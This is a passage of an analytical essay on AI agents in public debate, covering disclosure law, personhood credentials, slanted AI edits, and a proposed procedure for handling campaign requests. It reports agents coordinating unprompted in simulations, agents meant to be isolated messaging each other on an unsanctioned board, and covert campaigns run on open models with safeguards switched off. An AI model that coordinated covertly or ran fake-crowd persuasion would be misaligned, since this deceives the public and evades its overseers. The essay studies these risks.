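Providers also have to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Forum readers won't see these marks. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. These matters include health and the environment, so the company would have to label posts about fumes.

Text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission limits this exemption by expecting the reviewer at least to check the facts, and the responsible party to publish its contact details somewhere easy to find. A company that relied on the exemption for its invented neighbours would have to admit publicly that it was responsible for their posts.

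Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July and postponed several other parts of it. Within Article 50, it delayed only the machine-readable marking requirement, and only for systems already on the market. Providers of those systems had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so all of Article 50 now applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

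Private individuals have fewer duties. In Case E, where fifty residents' assistants drift to the same view, the residents aren't deployers, so they can post what the model helped them write without a visible label. In Case D, where residents send agents to speak for them, the agents' provider has to build disclosure into them.

Researchers may also be exempt from these duties. The Act excludes systems developed and put into use solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A European team that repeated the secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView might therefore not break Article 50. Its subjects would have to rely on research ethics and data protection law.

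The Commission's guidelines also call for agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting" as well as their artificial nature, so that people know who has delegated authority and who is accountable. This would do much to expose fake crowds. But the guidelines aren't binding, and Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI. The EU's Court of Justice could decide that the Commission has interpreted the article too broadly.

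It is also unclear what would satisfy the Commission. The passage was written for agents that make bookings and negotiate contracts, where the other side needs to know who will pay. If it also requires a tenant's agent to name her on a public forum, her landlord will learn that she is the one complaining about his blower.

### California's bot law

Since July 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has made it illegal to use a bot to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the user is also knowingly trying to deceive that person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this section.

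The law might cover the blower company, because the company wants sales. The company could argue that it deceived nobody about the content, since everything its personas posted about noise and fumes was true. A court might answer that "I live on Mill Lane and can't sleep" is also content. The law would not cover a charity that ran the same personas to change what people disapprove of, if it had no product to sell and no election to influence.

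The definition of a bot leaves another gap. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* notes that it covers accounts where "all or substantially all" of the posts don't come from a person. A company could argue that an account isn't a bot if an employee writes a third of its posts.

AB 410, a bill to amend the law, passed the State Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). California's newer law on comments to public agencies applies whether or not a sale or a vote is involved, but it doesn't cover forum posts.

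### Disclosure in the 2026 midterms

American states have legislated much more actively on AI in political advertising. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* counts more than 30 states with such a law by June 2026, and no federal rule. Most of these laws require a label on deepfakes. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, Minnesota instead bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, even labelled ones, if they are circulated to injure the candidate or influence an election. Many state laws apply only for a set period before an election.

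The November 2026 midterms were a large test of these laws. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. More than 70% didn't disclose the use of AI. In the 2024 campaigns, the group detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads.

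An earlier count suggests that ads with more money behind them were less likely to disclose their use of AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) covers 164 ads, 69% of which had no disclaimer. Those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 each, compared with roughly $350,000 for each ad with a disclaimer.

The true rate of non-disclosure is probably higher than 70%, because the researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers and may have missed realistic ads without one. If they missed as many undisclosed ads as they found, the rate would be over 80%.

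But this figure doesn't show how often campaigns broke the law. Some of the videos used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and a law on deepfakes of candidates wouldn't cover that. Other ads may have run in states without a disclosure law, or outside the period when one applied.

Enforcement can also come too late to help voters. In July, OPB (2026) reported that Oregon's secretary of state was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress who had already lost the primary, had failed to disclose AI in videos he posted during that campaign. Courts have also stopped some laws before they had much effect. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a federal judge blocked much of one California law on political deepfakes in 2024 as probably too broad, and a court struck down another after X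 challenged it.

A label also doesn't correct a false message. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that such ads may influence voters even when they know AI made them.

Agents will probably be harder to regulate than these videos. Federal law requires most paid campaign ads to name who paid for them, so officials usually know whom to investigate. With an unlabelled agent on a forum, officials would first have to find out that it is an agent and then who runs it.

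### The right to speak anonymously

Requiring every account to carry a real name would make that search easier, but in the United States the requirement would face a challenge under *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, the 1995 case about a woman's unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Ohio had defended its ban on anonymous leaflets partly as a way to prevent fraud. The Supreme Court accepted that aim but struck down the ban because it also covered honest leaflets and Ohio already had other laws against false campaign statements. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that people are much less likely to lie if they have to sign what they write.

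His argument is stronger for AI agents, which have no reputation among the neighbours to lose. But the majority's reasoning still protects the person behind the agent, since a tenant doesn't obviously lose her right to an unsigned leaflet because software wrote it or handed it out. An American law that required her agent to name her would therefore be open to challenge. A law that only required the agent to disclose that it is AI would be easier to defend, because that identifies nobody. Companies and campaigns have a weaker claim to secrecy. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court upheld rules that make the sponsors of election ads identify themselves.

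Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, warn that enforcing bot disclosure laws could unmask anonymous human speakers. This can happen even if the law requires only an AI label. If Ben reports the tenant's unlabelled account as a bot, her simplest defence is to reveal who she is. Anyone who wanted to expose a critic could make the same accusation.

### Proving that someone is a person

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose a way around this problem in *Personhood credentials*. A personhood credential is a digital token that lets someone prove she is a real person without revealing which one. It might work like this on the forum:

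1. The tenant visits an issuer, perhaps a government office, which checks that she is a person and hasn't already had a credential from it.
2. Her phone stores a secret that the issuer has approved.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone proves mathematically that it holds an approved secret, without showing the secret itself.
4. The forum receives a pseudonym that is always the same for her on that site and different on every other site.

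If she tries to open a second account, the forum will recognise the pseudonym. But it can't learn her name, and even if the forum and the issuer compared records, they couldn't connect her posts to her. An employee of the blower company could open only one account this way.

The company could still pay fifty residents to lend it their credentials, though that would cost more than inventing people, and any of the fifty might reveal the scheme. If there were five issuers, one person might also collect a credential from each and open five accounts. Relying on a single issuer would prevent this but would let that issuer shut a dissident out of public debate by refusing her a credential. A credential also shows only that a person holds the account, and that person may still let an AI write every word.

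### Fifty labelled agents

Suppose the company drops the disguise and runs fifty agents, each with a clear AI label. The existing rules would do little to stop it:

| Rule | Must an agent disclose that it is AI? | Must it name its principal? | Is there a limit on how many agents one principal runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | Only according to the Commission's non-binding guidelines | No |
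| California's bot law | Disclosure protects the user from liability for deception about a sale or a vote | No | No |
| State laws on AI in political ads | Often, if the ad contains a deepfake | Not usually, though separate rules cover who paid | No |

A platform can set its own limit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, but not a small town's forum, to assess the risks from inauthentic and automated use.

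The missing limit matters more when agents don't have to disclose their principals. If all fifty labels read only "AI agent", the company's agents look like the agents that fifty residents send in Case D. Readers know that software is speaking but can't tell whether one organisation or fifty neighbours object to petrol blowers. If every label also included the company's name, the number of agents would be much less misleading, though the agents could still crowd other people out.

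Readers can count principals without knowing their names. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use personhood credentials to vouch for the AI agents that act for them. Each agent on the forum could then display its principal's pseudonym. Readers would count fifty agents with the same pseudonym as one principal, and they could count the tenant as another without her landlord learning who she is.

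## How should a model limit its own persuasion and coordination?

Even if a forum can count the principals behind its agents, all the agents may run on the same model. If that model favors one view, labels and credentials won't correct the bias. Developers therefore have to build some restraint into the model.

### One choice in millions of conversations

When one campaigner decides to bring up leaf blowers with everyone she meets, other campaigners may decide differently. But copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to make the same choice in similar conversations. Their answers vary with the user's wording and with some randomness in text generation, but a tendency learned in training can affect all of them.

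OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose 1% of them discuss a contested norm with its model, and the model's lean changes the minds of 0.5% of those people. Then 60,000 of the 12 million people who discuss the norm change their minds, all in the same direction. The percentages are invented, but they show how a large effect can be almost invisible locally, with only one person changing their mind in a town with 20,000 users.

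Suppose the same 12 million people each talk to a friend instead. The friends also change 60,000 minds, but each friend is equally likely to lean either way. Most of the changes cancel out, and the net movement will usually be under 500 people. Real friends lean the same way to some extent because they read the same news. If 55% of the changes went one way, the net movement would be about 6,000 people, a tenth of the model's effect.

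This doesn't mean the model should keep quiet. Suppose the model and each of the friends are right 90% of the time, and the friends make their mistakes independently. On each question, the friends move about 54,000 people towards the right view and 6,000 towards the wrong one. The model moves all 60,000 towards the right view on nine questions out of ten, and towards the wrong one on the tenth. On average, the friends and the model move the same number of people towards the right view.

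So the case for restraint needs a further premise, that one error shared by many people does more damage than the same number of separate errors. This seems plausible for norms. When 6,000 people are wrong, the other 54,000 can argue with them, but when the model is wrong, many of the people who might have noticed will have asked the same model. The premise is weaker where people can check the answer independently. For example, if instruments show that fumes are reaching the classrooms, a model that tells 12 million people so is only informing them.

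A model's refusals are also correlated across its copies. If every copy declined to help people campaign against petrol blowers but helped people defend them, the model would push opinion one way without stating a view. This correlation is therefore a stronger reason to treat both sides by the same standard than to stay silent.

### Edits that change what people say

A model can also shift opinion when someone has only asked it to tidy up a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to rewrite human-written texts on 13 contested topics as better social media posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled known examples from each side. The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, since users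 would be unlikely to post them.

Even the remaining rewrites were slanted. One of Google's Gemma models made short posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Models from different developers mostly slanted posts the same way, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same internet text. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary of the research by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models tended to favour, and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

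Part of this may come from a tendency toward positive wording rather than a political lean. The Gemma model made both the short posts about Hillary Clinton and those about Donald Trump more favourable. But that can't be the whole explanation, given the results on atheism and the death penalty. Positive rewording can also do harm in a dispute about norms, because it softens complaints.

A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of how it edits. The correlation between the opinions models stated and the direction of their edits was only 0.41. When asked for a statement on atheism, the models wrote about it favourably, but they edited other people's posts against it.

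Tsirtsis and colleagues also worked out how such edits could build up when people read each other's edited posts. In their model, each person's opinion mixes her initial opinion with those she reads. The AI pulls every post partway towards a point it treats as neutral, so they call it an "invisible neighbor" of everyone on the network.

Suppose everyone on the leaf-blower forum starts at 0.5, halfway between accepting petrol blowers and condemning them. Each resident gives 20% of the weight to her starting opinion and 80% to the posts she reads. The assistant edits every post, moving it a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so the first posts come out at 0.53. Opinions stop moving at the value x that satisfies

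x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8)

which is about 0.586. The final shift is nearly three times the size of the first edit. But if residents gave half the weight to their starting opinions, they would settle at about 0.527, and the shift would be slightly smaller than the edit. So whether a network amplifies a lean depends on how stubborn its members are, as well as on how many of them use the tool. The researchers' simulations on real network data from X and Facebook also showed small biases accumulating, but nobody has yet measured this in a real community.

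An operator's instructions can also make a model favor one side. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the model Grok to add context to what a user is reading. When the researchers recreated the feature for posts about abortion, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". The instruction doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may never have considered the subject.

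### Agents that team up

Coordination can also arise without instructions. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 imitated real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

The researchers ran the campaign in three ways. In the first, the ten agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which other agents shared it. In the third, they met privately every five rounds to propose tactics, and a separate agent ranked the proposals. As the campaign became more organised, the ten agents interacted more with each other, their messages grew more alike, they shared the same posts more often, and the hashtag caught on faster.

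Knowing who was on their side was enough for the agents in the second version to coordinate almost as closely as those that held meetings. Nobody had told them to support each other's posts, but they did so in much the same way as the accounts in real influence campaigns.

Orlando and colleagues had told these agents to campaign, so the result isn't evidence that agents take up causes on their own. They also ran each version only three times, with language models as the audience. But agents have coordinated without permission outside such simulations. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A developer who wants agents to campaign separately will have to tell them to do so and check that they do.

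### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes a document describing how it wants its models to behave. (Anthropic's constitution for its own model, Claude, was not consulted.) The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), prohibited helping anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. Neither users nor developers could override this rule. Political persuasion aimed at a broad audience was allowed, as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The document gave these examples:

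| Request | Intended response |
|---|---|
| A persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice | Write it |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse, but offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him |
| Posts that use economic worries to turn British 18- to 25-year-olds against the government | Refuse, but offer posts about the economy for a broad audience |
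| A father of two who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind | Give him general arguments for the other candidate and information on what he cares about, without tailored persuasion |

The father's case seems harsh, since he is asking about his own vote. OpenAI's reason was that otherwise anyone could get tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

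These rules depended mainly on whom a message was for, so they were a poor fit for the blower company's campaign. Its fifty posts address the whole town and exploit nobody in particular, and a quarrel about lawns might not count as politics. Another rule told the model not to mislead third parties by default, but a user or developer could override it with an explicit instruction. The campaign would have conflicted more clearly with OpenAI's broader commitment not to let its models be used for manipulation at scale, and with its usage policies. OpenAI noted that some misuse, such as spam, is hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because it depends on what people do with the text later. That is true if the company asks for one post at a time, but a model asked for fifty invented neighbours in a single request can recognise the misuse from the request itself.

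A separate section prohibited the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis, refusal to discuss controversial topics, or psychological manipulation. On disputed moral questions such as euthanasia, the model was generally supposed to explain the context without taking a side, but it had to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

A developer could still give the model an agenda. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. This is a weakness in a private chat and a bigger one on a forum, where the people reading an agent's posts haven't chosen to use the product.

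OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask it to take a perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

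Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the most basic commitments, including the one on manipulation at scale, had not changed. Two additions apply directly to campaigning. The first is that a model shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or doing it indirectly. The second is a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". A model may point out something that a user could later regret overlooking, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

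This warning matters more now that OpenAI is asking models to use more judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Those are also the situations where a bias from training can most affect what a model does.

OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. An early audit, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025), tested models on 46 statements from an earlier version, with 20 prompts for each, and used language models to judge the replies. GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

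These figures are out of date, because much newer models have replaced GPT-4.1. They also don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, since the researchers chose prompts that would produce failures as well as successes. The judges were sometimes too literal, marking models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency because the rule called for generic advice. But even a small failure rate would matter. If a current model broke the rules in 1% of the 12 million conversations in the earlier illustration, it would break them in 120,000 conversations.

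### When someone asks a model to campaign

The tests for legitimate advocacy, together with the argument about copies, suggest a procedure. A model that receives a request to campaign could go through these steps, and change or refuse whichever part of the request fails:

1. Find out whom the campaign is for and who will answer for it. If nobody will, don't run it.
2. Speak as one labelled agent for each principal, and never as people who don't exist.
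3. Remove false claims, and mention the best point on the other side.
4. Give people facts that bear on their situation, but don't look for a person's weak points.
5. Imagine the same request from the opposing side, and check that it would get the same treatment.
6. Agree in advance how much to post, when to stop and how replies will reach the principal.
7. Don't seek support from other agents. If the principal wants several agents to work together, the people behind all of them have to agree and say so publicly.

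Step 5 is included because when a widely used model answers one side, other copies of it are probably answering the other. A human speechwriter can work for one side and leave the other to find its own speechwriter. Equal treatment means applying the same standard to both sides, even if the results differ. If the petrol company's main claim is false and the battery company's is true, the model will have to cut more from the petrol company's leaflet.

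The swap has limits, because a model that would help residents welcome a family of a minority religion doesn't have to help others shun them. Someone therefore has to decide which norms are open to reasonable dispute, and in practice that will usually be the model's developer. The developer should at least publish the rules it uses, so that people who disagree can object.

### When the model has a view of its own

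Suppose that nobody has asked the model to campaign, but it consistently judges that petrol blowers are wrong. How much it should say depends on the question and on what the user wants from it:

| Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The user asks about a grave and settled wrong, such as slavery | Say plainly that it is wrong |
| The user relies on a false factual claim | Correct it, whichever side that helps |
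| The user sincerely asks for the model's view on a contested norm | Give it briefly with the best objection, or openly decline |
| The user asks for something else, such as an edit | Keep the view out of the work |
| The user asks for help that the model judges seriously wrong | Refuse openly, and don't secretly do the job badly |

One of the sample answers in the 2025 document doesn't quite meet this standard. It lets a model reply that it has no opinions when asked whether it believes in affirmative action. But the editing results suggest that models often favor one side of contested topics, whatever they say about themselves. It would be more accurate for a model to say that it prefers not to take a side, and that its training may have made it favor one.

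If the model gives its view, it should add that other copies would probably say the same, so the user doesn't count matching answers from several assistants as independent opinions. It also shouldn't raise its view again in later conversations unless the user asks, because a model that talks with many people and keeps returning to the subject is in effect campaigning.

An agent has good reasons not to seek out others that share its view, even when it is confident in that view. Agreement from copies of the same model adds almost nothing to the evidence, but a hundred agreeing agents can look like a movement. The other agents also have their own principals. If one agent persuades the nurse's agent to join its cause, she loses her representative and may not find out for weeks.

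Mistakes are also harder to correct in a group of agents. A principal who notices that her agent has got something wrong can tell it to stop. But if ten agents are repeating and praising each other's posts, one principal's correction leaves nine still spreading the mistake, and they may persuade the tenth again.

The agent can raise its concern with a person instead. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's 2026 document asks the model to flag its disagreements with decisions. An agent that believes the forum's moderators have ignored evidence about fumes can tell its principal, who can pursue the matter or drop it. A correct view will sometimes have no effect, but the agent will still have given its reasons to someone who can act on them, without making the view look more popular than it is.

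### One request, from start to finish

Suppose Anna belongs to a group of twelve residents who want quieter streets. She asks an AI agent to turn the town against petrol leaf blowers. She wants it to write thirty forum posts from different neighbours, send Ben, who is lonely, a private message that will "really get to" him, and recruit the other residents' agents.

The agent first asks who is responsible for the campaign. Anna says she is and gives the moderators her name. The agent then turns down the request for thirty neighbours because the group has only twelve members. It offers to post for the group from one labelled account and to help any member write her own post. Before drafting anything, it asks each member what she has noticed herself, because otherwise all twelve posts could repeat the model's opinion in different styles.

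Anna wrote in her notes that the fumes are giving children asthma, but she has no evidence for this. Three parents told her they have smelled fumes outside the school, so the agent writes that instead. It adds that raking takes longer and could cost gardeners money. Anna would prefer to leave that out, but the agent explains that readers will hear it from the gardeners anyway, and that it would likewise ask the gardeners to mention the night nurse.

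It won't use Ben's loneliness, but it offers to write him a short note, signed by Anna, saying that his neighbour works nights and asking whether he could mow his lawn in the late afternoon. The note may well affect him, but it would do so by telling him something he would want to know.

For the swap, the agent imagines that the gardeners have asked it to help defend petrol blowers. It would offer them one labelled account, help with members' own posts and the same check on their claims. It also rereads its draft to see whether it has made Anna's complaint stronger or weaker than she did. If it has, it shows her the difference and lets her choose.

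Anna and the agent agree on two posts a week for a month. The agent will send her every reply, and she will decide at the end of the month whether to continue. It doesn't contact the other agents, but suggests that she speak to the residents who sent them.

Anna then asks what the agent itself thinks, and its answer stays out of the posts. It says that it would favour a rule against early-morning use, that the burden on gardeners is the best reason to hesitate, and that her neighbours' assistants may well say the same if they run on the same model.

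Anna ends up with a smaller campaign than she wanted. The procedure wouldn't stop her from taking her original request to an open model with its safeguards switched off, as the operators of several covert campaigns did in 2026. It only prevents the models that most people use from doing the same work for anyone who asks.

### Does reticence protect the status quo?

If a model keeps its moral views to itself, existing norms keep whatever support they have. OpenAI recognised part of this problem in its 2025 document, which described refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

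Reticence in the procedure means that the model withholds its own unrequested support from both reformers and defenders of the old norm. It can still give reformers a good deal of help, as it did Anna. It explains the case for change, corrects false claims that defend the old norm, and helps reformers write.

The objection is harder to answer if we imagine such a model in the 1780s, when slavery was still widely defended. Under today's rules, a model should call slavery wrong because hardly anyone now doubts that it is. Many people doubted it in 1788, so under the same rules the model would probably have treated slavery as a contested question and explained both sides, even though slavery was an atrocity.

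This is a real drawback of reticence. But a model without that restraint would campaign for whatever it believed, and one trained on the books, newspapers and laws of 1788 might well have believed that slavery was acceptable. Reticence would have limited the model's influence whether it was right or wrong about slavery. Whether the benefit outweighs the drawback depends on how reliable a model's moral judgement is when it departs from common opinion, and there is currently no agreed way to measure that.

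The model could at least have refused to work on a slave trader's advertisement and helped Equiano and Newton publish. A model that withholds its opinions doesn't have to take part in everything that is legal.

### Is neutrality a stance too?

Even a model that never states a view has to decide which views to mention and how much space to give each. In its 2025 document, OpenAI told models to allocate attention according to how widely people accept a position and how strong the evidence for it is. These criteria can conflict because a new norm has few supporters at first. Allocating space by acceptance will give it less than the norm it challenges, even if the arguments for it are better.

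The objection is correct that no answer is neutral in every sense, but a model can still have more or less influence, even if people disagree about where neutral is. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' equations, one number describes the position the AI pulls posts towards, and another describes how strongly it pulls them. People who disagree about the first number can still agree to reduce the second. A tool that leaves Anna's complaint as strong as she wrote it has less influence than one that shifts its strength a tenth of the way towards any other level.

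This reply works best for editing, where there is an original to compare with. When Ben asks an open question about leaf blowers, there is no original, and the model has to choose what to include. In that situation, developers can check for consistency, for instance by swapping the sides in a question and seeing whether the model requires more evidence from one of them. They can also let users ask for the arguments the model left out. These steps don't make the answer neutral, but they make the model's choices easier to see and dispute.

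### Could models freeze today's norms?

A model learns from existing text, so if millions of people consult it about right and wrong, it may keep pulling them back towards the norms of the year its training ended. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies a related danger in a mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants.

In their model, each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and gradually updates it. The user adapts to changing circumstances, but the assistant also pulls her towards its picture of her, which is always somewhat out of date. Let α be the share of the gap by which the assistant pulls her back at each step, and λ the share of the gap by which it updates its picture. If circumstances change at a steady pace, and we leave out other people's influence and random changes, their equations imply that she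 trails behind those circumstances

1 + α/λ

times as far as she would without the assistant. With α at 0.1, an assistant that closes half the gap at each step makes her trail 1.2 times as far. One that closes only 2% makes her trail six times as far. An assistant that never updated would resemble a model trained once on old text, and the user would fall further and further behind.

In a model by Tomašev and colleagues, people rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not the person or the assistant still fits the circumstances. They call this a trust trap, and the user might not notice the mismatch. They conclude that fixed alignment risks locking values in, and that assistants that adapt would reduce this risk.

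Reticence also helps here, because a model that volunteers fewer moral opinions does less to promote old ones. But it doesn't solve the problem, since the model judges which questions are still open from the same outdated training text. If people reopened a dispute ten years ago and the model still treats it as settled, it will volunteer opinions where it should hold back.

Updating quickly is also risky. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that the values best suited to a society's circumstances are morally right, and they note that resisting a social change can sometimes be a duty. A model that followed every change in what people post would also follow changes that a company had faked. If the blower company's fifty personas taught the town's assistants that residents now condemn petrol, the assistants would repeat that claim to people who had never read the forum.

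How a developer updates a model therefore matters as much as how often. New evidence about fumes should change the model's answers at once. The model should include a new argument among the views it presents as soon as someone makes it well, even if few people have accepted it. But a rise in the number of posts on one side should have little effect on its answers until someone has checked how many people are behind them.
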